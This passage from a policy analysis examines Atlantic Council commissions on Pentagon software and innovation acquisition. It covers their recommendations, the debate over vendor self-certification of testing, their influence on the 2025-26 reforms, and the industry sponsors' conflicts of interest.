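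Their main argument is that if a war starts this decade, US forces will fight mostly with the ships, aircraft and vehicles they already have, and new software is often the quickest way to improve that equipment. In one hypothetical case, a weapon system can't detect a new type of enemy drone, so the problem goes to the top of the list for the next update, and the suppliers work with operators to fix it within weeks.

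The nine recommendations are grouped under technology, process and people. The technology recommendations start with data. Pentagon teams often build small AI projects from scratch, without access to earlier code or data, and new leaders may start over again. The commission wanted a shared repository of data, models and development tools. An Army division working on target recognition, for example, could begin with existing infrared data instead of collecting its own. Companies would get approved data sets for demonstrating their products.

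Each military service would also put one office in charge of making its systems work together. Many of these systems use their own proprietary software, and nobody tests the links between them until a large exercise. The office would use simulations to find problems earlier. The last technology recommendation, on testing, is the most controversial.

The recommendations on process would make commercial software the default. The law already favors commercial products, but the authors argue that the Pentagon still writes software it could buy. A program would have to justify custom development early, and companies could appeal a finding that no commercial product was suitable. The Pentagon's "software factories", which develop software in-house, might lose staff while the budget for licenses grew.

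Buying can be cheaper because many customers share the cost of updates. It can also leave the Pentagon dependent on a supplier that raises its prices or refuses a change. The commission warned against "unrealistic demands for source code", though it wanted the Pentagon to be able to update or replace an unsatisfactory product. Many of the industry commissioners' companies sell software to the military and would benefit from the new default, which is a reason to examine the cost comparisons program by program.

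The commission would also have exempted software from JCIDS, except in the largest acquisition programs. Congress had already exempted programs on the software pathway, but the commission's version would also have covered upgrades to existing weapons on any pathway. Officials would have kept a list of tasks and reordered it as users reported problems, instead of fixing detailed requirements years ahead. The Pentagon has since closed JCIDS, but the services still have to decide how to manage their own software requirements.

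Funding rules cause another delay. Research, procurement and operations money each pay for different things, and software doesn't fit the categories well because developers keep changing it after delivery. Programs can spend months or years debating which kind of money to use. The commission proposed letting any money Congress had approved for a software capability pay for any work on it, including development, licenses and maintenance. Using research money for all software work, as the Army had decided to do, would force software to compete with hardware for the same funds.

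The recommendations on people include a course of about a week for senior leaders and placements of several months in software companies. The commission also wanted a cadre of 50 to 100 experienced engineers who would advise program offices and commands on what to buy and how to connect it, but would not write the software themselves. Congress had ordered such a cadre in the fiscal 2022 NDAA, but the Pentagon had paid for only a handful of people. Nearly 75 programs were using the software pathway in early 2025, so even the full cadre would be thinly spread. Some members would work part-time while keeping jobs in industry, which the commission acknowledged would require a review of conflict-of-interest rules.

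### Goals for speed and quality

The process group also includes a set of measures for tracking software programs. The main numerical goals are:

| Measure | Goal |
|---|---|
| Updates put into operational use | More than one a week |
| Time from the start of development to first use | Less than six months |
| Time to fix a critical problem, including testing and approval | Less than one day |
| Changes that disrupt the system | Less than 10 percent, depending on the type of software |
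| Customers who rate the software as highly valuable | More than 80 percent |

The goals follow commercial practice, and the authors expect the Pentagon to adapt them. It would have to, because with weekly updates, a failure rate just under 10 percent would still mean about five disruptive updates a year. A ship's crew could not tolerate that in missile defense software, even if an office could in a scheduling program.

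None of the measures tracks an AI system's accuracy or how well it works when an enemy interferes with it. The software that did badly in the 2021 targeting test could have met every speed goal, and users who believed its inflated accuracy rating might have been satisfied with it.

### What self-certification could miss

Weekly updates would overwhelm a testing system built around long trials on physical ranges. The commission wanted more simulation, along with joint teams that would share data from development through use in the field. It also suggested that the Pentagon explore letting experienced companies certify some of their own products, using standards developed with the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center.

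Self-certification could save the most time on routine changes. A company with good automated tests could check a small update overnight, while a government team might need weeks just to schedule a trial. Government testers could then concentrate on new or dangerous systems.

But a company has a financial interest in passing its own product, and it may not have access to the other systems the product must work with. It may also fail to look for the right problem. In McNamara and colleagues' example of digital testing, DIU tests drone swarms on government infrastructure and may discover hostile code in a commercial component. A supplier that trusted the component might never have checked for it. McNamara and colleagues do not explain who would audit the companies' results or which software would be too dangerous for self-certification.

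Supporters of faster delivery also worry about testing. Schmidt and Guertin (2025) point out in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that the Navy has shown it can update combat software during a deployment. Schmidt used to be the Pentagon's director of operational testing. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert (2026) argue in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that military superiority increasingly depends on software, but they still treat testing as a dilemma.

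As a compromise, the government could approve the testing process instead of every update. The Pentagon's November 2025 acquisition strategy includes plans for "accredited test pipelines that enable continuous updates to fielded systems", according to Naval Postgraduate School's *Engineering the Software-Defined Enterprise* (2026). Independent testers would still need to check some of the results, because an approved process can miss new kinds of failure.

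### How much research the software report rests on

The software commission took 18 months, according to Defense Writers Group's *The Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (2025). Sources differ on the number of interviews. The PDF lists more than seventy "interviews and consultations", the acknowledgements in the web version list over fifty, and Axios' *Future of Defense* (2025) reported "60-plus". One version may count people and the other meetings, but neither explains the difference.

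Any of these totals is reasonable for a think tank. Interviews are a good way to find out where programs get stuck, but a weaker basis for estimating how much time or money a reform would save. The budget reform commission that Congress created had far more material, with over 400 interviews and nearly 1,100 experts in 24 months, according to the House Budget Committee's *PPBE Commission Releases Final Report* (2024).

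The PDF of the software report, McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin's *Atlantic Council Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (2025), is more reliable than the web version. The web version attributes an annual study of software delivery to the "Defense of the Realm Act", a British law from the First World War. The PDF correctly names DORA, a research program on software development. The web version also suggests hiring engineers through "Search Generative Experiences", a name for an AI search feature, where the PDF has "special government employees". The web version mentions ten recommendations but lists nine. These look like editing errors and do not affect the argument, but the web version also omits the six-month goal for first use.

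### The ReForge Commission

The third commission, the ReForge Commission, is more about factories than software. The Atlantic Council launched it on November 18, 2025, to plan how US industry could supply a long war. Its members are studying how to prepare for fighting in two regions at once, what to invest in manufacturing and stockpiles, and how to persuade private companies to prepare for a war that may not happen. The co-chairs are Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and Kathleen Hicks, who was deputy defense secretary when the first commission addressed several proposals to that office. The commission has more than twenty other members, according to Axios' *Hicks, Thornberry spearhead Atlantic Council defense study* (2025).

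The ReForge Commission has published little so far. In July 2026, the only work listed on the Atlantic Council's *The ReForge Commission* page was *How America can outproduce and outlast adversaries*, an opinion article from the previous December by the co-chairs, Hicks and Thornberry (2025). They promise not to measure their success "in the production of a report" and want people to judge the commission by whether it delivers practical recommendations that can change the defense industry.

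## Influence on policy and the role of sponsors

In the innovation commission's final report of January 2024, McNamara and colleagues claimed that the Pentagon and Congress had carried out six of the commission's ten recommendations, fully or in part, by November 2023. They listed developments under all ten but did not say which six they had counted. Many of these developments were House or Senate bills that had not yet become law.

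The commission gave an update after Congress passed the fiscal 2024 NDAA. In the Atlantic Council's *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* (2024), a slide presentation from October of that year, two of the earlier entries carry the note "Not in final bill". One would have extended small-business research awards into production, and the other was a $20 million pilot program for advanced capabilities. This is the strongest evidence in the update for each recommendation:

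| Recommendation | Strongest evidence by October 2024 |
|---|---|
| Modernize the requirements system | A section of the fiscal 2024 NDAA |
| Strengthen the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) | The defense secretary's decision to make it a direct report |
| Open research awards to companies with venture capital owners | Decisions by the Army, Navy, Air Force and the research agency DARPA |
| Manage programs as portfolios | The Navy's choice of one office to explore the idea |
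| Make it easier for technology companies to sell to the Pentagon | A Pentagon working group and an effort to find better practices |
| Create a bridge fund | $220 million in a House appropriations bill |
| Copy the Space Development Agency | A proposed fund in the same House bill |
| Merge budget lines | Advice from the budget reform commission and support in a Senate bill |
| Relax the limits on reprogramming | Advice from the budget reform commission |
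| Simplify budget documents | Advice from the budget reform commission |

The first five entries are decisions by Congress or the Pentagon, although some are small. The other five are bills or another commission's advice. The final report's evidence on reprogramming was that the budget commission's interim report mentioned the subject 215 times.

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, ordered the Pentagon to adopt the budget commission's proposals that it could carry out immediately, including a review of budget lines. The total could reach six or more if that order is counted, although the advice it put into effect came from the commission.

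### Actions that cite the commission or resemble its proposals

According to McNamara and colleagues, one official act cited the commission. In September 2023 the Navy's acquisition chief named PEO IWS, the office for integrated warfare systems, as the service's pilot for portfolio management. A citation in the order itself would be good evidence that the commission influenced the decision. But this account comes from the commission, and its 2024 update makes a more modest claim, that the Navy had chosen the office "to explore new portfolio management practices".

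The provision on requirements is the closest match among the laws. The commission wanted the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the services to form a team to modernize the process by September 2024. The Senate's bill called for a "streamlined" process, and the final act adopted that provision as Section 811, with amendments that included maximizing the use of commercial products, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The enacted text, reprinted in Wifcon's *Modernizing the Department of Defense Requirements Process*, put the vice chairman in charge and set a deadline of October 1, 2025. The interim report came first, so it could have influenced the bill. But complaints about JCIDS were already old, and lawmakers could have written a similar provision without reading the report.

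McNamara and colleagues listed DIU's promotion among the actions that followed the commission's interim report, which the Atlantic Council (2023) released on April 12, 2023. But the Pentagon had announced eight days earlier, on April 4, that DIU's new director, Doug Beck of Apple, would report directly to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, according to Defense News' *Apple's Beck to lead Defense Innovation Unit at Pentagon* (2023). The commission had also proposed putting DIU under the deputy secretary instead. Its members may have argued for a promotion in private, but the published recommendation can't have caused it.

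The report could have helped with the next step, when Congress wrote DIU's new position into the fiscal 2024 NDAA. In *Outpacing China*, Beck (2024) told the House Armed Services Committee about both steps and credited Austin with the first. The Pentagon had also been working on the wider problem itself, including through an effort begun in November 2022 that identified nearly 50 obstacles for companies, universities and other innovators (Department of Defense, 2024).

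The Replicator drone initiative is weaker evidence of the commission's influence. Hicks announced it in 2023 to counter China by fielding thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. McNamara and colleagues listed it under the proposal to copy the Space Development Agency, presumably because both involve buying existing technology quickly. The entry also includes a House hearing on Replicator and a Space Force acquisition official's praise for the agency. None of this shows that anyone acted on the commission's advice, and the 2024 update omits Replicator.

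### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The largest changes came under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and several resemble what the two commissions had proposed.

The first was the software memo of March 2025, which called for "essentially universal adoption" of the software pathway, according to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025). The Pentagon had posted the memo by March 7, before the software commission made its recommendations public in its final report on March 27. The commission had been meeting for more than a year, so officials may already have known its views.

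Ending JCIDS went further than either commission had asked. The innovation commission wanted to rebuild the system, and the software commission wanted to exempt most software from it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Hegseth's August 2025 memo gave officials 120 days to close JCIDS. A new board would study some of the forces' main problems and recommend funding for solutions. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025), one service official said the services could now go much faster, but asked whether they would be moving "in the right direction".

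There are at least three other explanations for the decision. The Department of War cited Executive Order 14265, which required a review of the process, as the basis for the November version of the memo. When Hegseth acted in August, the Section 811 deadline for reform was about six weeks away. And in a February 2025 paper on JCIDS, two other experts, Bill Greenwalt and Dan Patt, had advised the new administration to "burn it down". Palantir had helped pay for the innovation commission, but its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, credited the rival paper, writing that "Bill and Dan got results." Their advice was closer to what Hegseth did.

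Congress was working on its own alternative. As introduced, House bill H.R. 3838 had a section on speeding up requirements and would have created a new Joint Requirements Council. The final NDAA for fiscal 2026 supported capability portfolios and commercial products, as the innovation commission had, but by then the Pentagon had announced similar policies.

Of the 2025 reforms, the new portfolio acquisition executives most closely match the innovation commission's proposals. The commission had asked for a trial in five offices, but the Pentagon ordered the change throughout the department. In May 2026 the Department of the Navy (2026) put the mission systems work of several offices under one such executive. Those offices included PEO IWS, the pilot office from 2023, and PEO Digital, the subject of three of the commission's success stories. The Navy attributed the reorganization to the Pentagon's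 new acquisition system and did not mention the commission.

The November 2025 strategy also supports lighter cost-accounting rules, according to a law firm's summary, *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*. The commission had wanted these rules to apply to fewer contracts. The planned Joint Acceleration Reserve resembles the commission's bridge fund, since both would link successful experiments to procurement funding. The commission's proposals on reprogramming and merging budget lines have made less progress, and both still depend on Congress.

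### Why credit is hard to assign

Many groups had proposed similar reforms. The budget reform commission that Congress created also recommended merging budget lines and modernizing budget documents, and it considered several ways to change reprogramming. It had official standing and had conducted far more interviews, so lawmakers had more reason to listen to it than to Forward Defense.

Advice on software goes back even further. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, addressed many of the same issues in its 2019 study *Software Is Never Done*. The National Academies reprinted the study's table of 37 earlier studies. After so many reports, almost any reform of Pentagon software will match an earlier recommendation. The list also suggests that good advice had not been enough, and that the decisive change in 2025 may have been a defense secretary willing to act on it.

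Some people involved in the program's work also worked for or advised the government. Eric Lofgren, an author of the innovation commission's reports, left the project for a government job in February 2023, two months before the interim report came out. Deborah Lee James chaired the Defense Business Board, a Pentagon advisory body, while co-chairing the commission. Whitney McNamara had worked for the Defense Innovation Board. According to McNamara and colleagues, Peter Modigliani was advising the Pentagon's top acquisition officials through the company Govini by the time of the software report.

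These connections gave the authors a way to influence officials, but they also make that influence harder to measure. Modigliani could have given officials the same advice without the commission. The commissions could also have taken ideas from officials, since both interviewed Pentagon officials and congressional staff. An official's proposal could have gone into a report and then returned to the Pentagon with a former defense secretary's name on it. Such outside support can help an official win an argument, but the commission would not be the source of the idea. Drafts of a bill, or a staff member's account of where a provision came from, would be better evidence of influence than another close match.

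### Who paid for the work

Companies paid for much of the program's research on AI and software. The published acknowledgements name these sponsors:

| Work | Sponsors |
|---|---|
| *Eye to eye in AI* (2022) | Accrete AI |
| Innovation commission (final report 2024) | Booz Allen Hamilton as lead sponsor; Accrete AI, ACT1 Federal, Applied Intuition, Palantir, Peraton, Primer AI, Rebellion Defense, Schmidt Futures, Snowpoint Ventures |
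| Software commission (final report 2025) | Booz Allen Hamilton, CAE, Helsing, Lockheed Martin and Second Front Systems as lead sponsors; Aalyria, Accrete AI, Adarga, Domino Data Lab, Edge Case Research, Fathom5, Fortem Technologies, Kodiak Robotics, Latent AI, Peraton, Primer AI, Saab, Saronic, Scale AI, Skydio |
| *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (2026) | Leidos, Primer AI, Latent AI, Edge Case |

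A separate list in the innovation commission's report names an eleventh sponsor, Epirus. Several companies supported more than one project. Primer AI supported both commissions and the 2026 study, and Accrete AI supported both commissions and the 2022 study.

Of the software commission's 21 industry commissioners, 20 were executives from its 20 sponsors, one from each. The other was Adam Hammer of Roadrunner Venture Studios, which was not a sponsor. All eight industry commissioners on the innovation commission at its end came from sponsors, and the remaining sponsors had supplied former members. Sponsorship and seats were therefore probably linked. Companies that could not or did not want to pay had much less chance of joining the commissions, as did critics of the industry.

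Some of the regular commissioners had financial interests too. Josh Wolfe of the innovation commission co-founded Lux Capital, which invests in military AI companies. Trae Stephens of the software commission was a partner at Founders Fund, an early investor in the weapons company Anduril. Among the leaders, Mark Esper was a partner in a venture capital firm during the innovation commission, and Christine Fox had a governance or advisory role at Palantir during the software commission. Stephen Rodriguez, who directed both commissions, was a director or adviser of ten venture-backed companies, including Applied Intuition, which sponsored the innovation commission. The reports' biographies and lists of members disclose most of these positions.

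### What the sponsors stood to gain

The clearest conflict of interest is in the software commission's support for buying commercial software by default, since many of its sponsors sell software. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to publish estimates of its demand for each type of software so that companies could plan their research. Self-certification would save vendors time and money.

The sponsors' interests were not identical, however. The commission wanted large contractors to use commercial software by default as well. That could help a small software company but take some development work away from Lockheed Martin, and the sponsors included both kinds of company.

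Defenders of the arrangement can reasonably point out that the reports name their sponsors and that donors must accept the Atlantic Council's control of the content. Companies that have tried to sell to the Pentagon know where the process gets stuck, and a commission without them would miss useful evidence. The law already favored commercial products, so the software commission was asking officials to enforce an existing preference.

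A software study with different backing gives some support to the commission's conclusions. The National Academies conducted it at DARPA's request, with a committee from universities, the defense community and commercial software companies. The committee found that commercial vendors might do better than government programs at delivering reliable software and adapting it to new needs. It also recommended shared collections of software that different programs could reuse, which resembles the commission's proposal for AI tools. This committee had industry members too, but the proposals clearly appealed to people who were not among the commission's sponsors.

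The same study offers less support for self-certification. Enemies will try to break military software, and a weapon may go years without facing a real attack, so simple flaws can survive until combat. The committee concluded that neither testing nor a review of the developer's methods is enough to establish that software is secure. It wanted developers, even those with good records, to build an "assurance case", a body of evidence that they update whenever the software changes and that reviewers check often. It also recommended mathematical proofs of correctness for the most critical parts.

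The overlap between sponsors and commissioners shows a shared interest in the recommendations, but not that a sponsor changed a finding. Company executives could have agreed with the authors from the start, and the council could have chosen authors who were already friendly to industry, so donors would have had no need to interfere. That possibility is harder to guard against than a donor's demand to rewrite a paragraph, because rules about control of content do not affect who gets invited.

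### The Brennan Center's case against industry influence

Toh and Ayoub (2026) argue more broadly, in *The Business of Military AI*, that companies selling military AI have presented it as the difference between winning and losing a war, and themselves as uniquely qualified to supply it. They believe this has encouraged the Pentagon to take shortcuts in buying and testing before it has adequate rules. Their paper was published by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University.

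Defense technology companies have growing access to government. Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about double what it spent in 2020, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, about triple. Older contractors still spend more; Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million in 2025. A former Anduril executive became undersecretary of the Army, though he promised to stay out of most matters affecting the company. Shyam Sankar of Palantir and executives from three other technology companies joined a special Army Reserve unit that advises on AI.

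Part of Toh and Ayoub's argument applies directly to the software commission's recommendation to buy commercial software by default. The Pentagon can normally demand certified cost data for large contracts without enough competition, but products that count as commercial are exempt, on the theory that other customers keep the price down. Since the 1990s, a product developed mainly for the military has been able to qualify if it is "of a type" that civilians use. Toh and Ayoub report that Honeywell doubled the price of a Chinook helicopter engine after the engine received commercial status. The Pentagon has also applied the exemption to licenses for Palantir's Maven Smart System.

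This is a serious problem for software that a company has heavily adapted for military use, because it has no good civilian price comparison. It matters much less for an ordinary office program with thousands of customers. The software commission wanted officials to compare the full costs of buying and building. That would help, but the seller may be the only one who knows what an adapted product cost to make.

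Toh and Ayoub also found gaps in testing. Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees tests of major weapons. In 2022, a DIU review found that contractors often omitted basic details about their algorithms from responsible AI worksheets, and that the Pentagon depended on vendors "to self-monitor". These findings are another reason to be cautious about self-certification.

Critics made similar objections to the defense policy bill that Congress considered in 2025. The Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* said that the bill would have cut cost disclosures and testing requirements, and that it had broad support from the defense industry. In July, Ayoub told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that leading AI companies were "framing too much regulation as a national security liability".

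The Brennan Center's evidence is stronger on the gaps in the rules than on who caused them. Lobbying and government jobs show that companies had access, but the war in Ukraine, competition with China and Hegseth's preference for speed also pushed the Pentagon toward faster adoption, so it is hard to determine how much responsibility the companies bear. The pricing and testing problems would need attention even if the companies had never lobbied.
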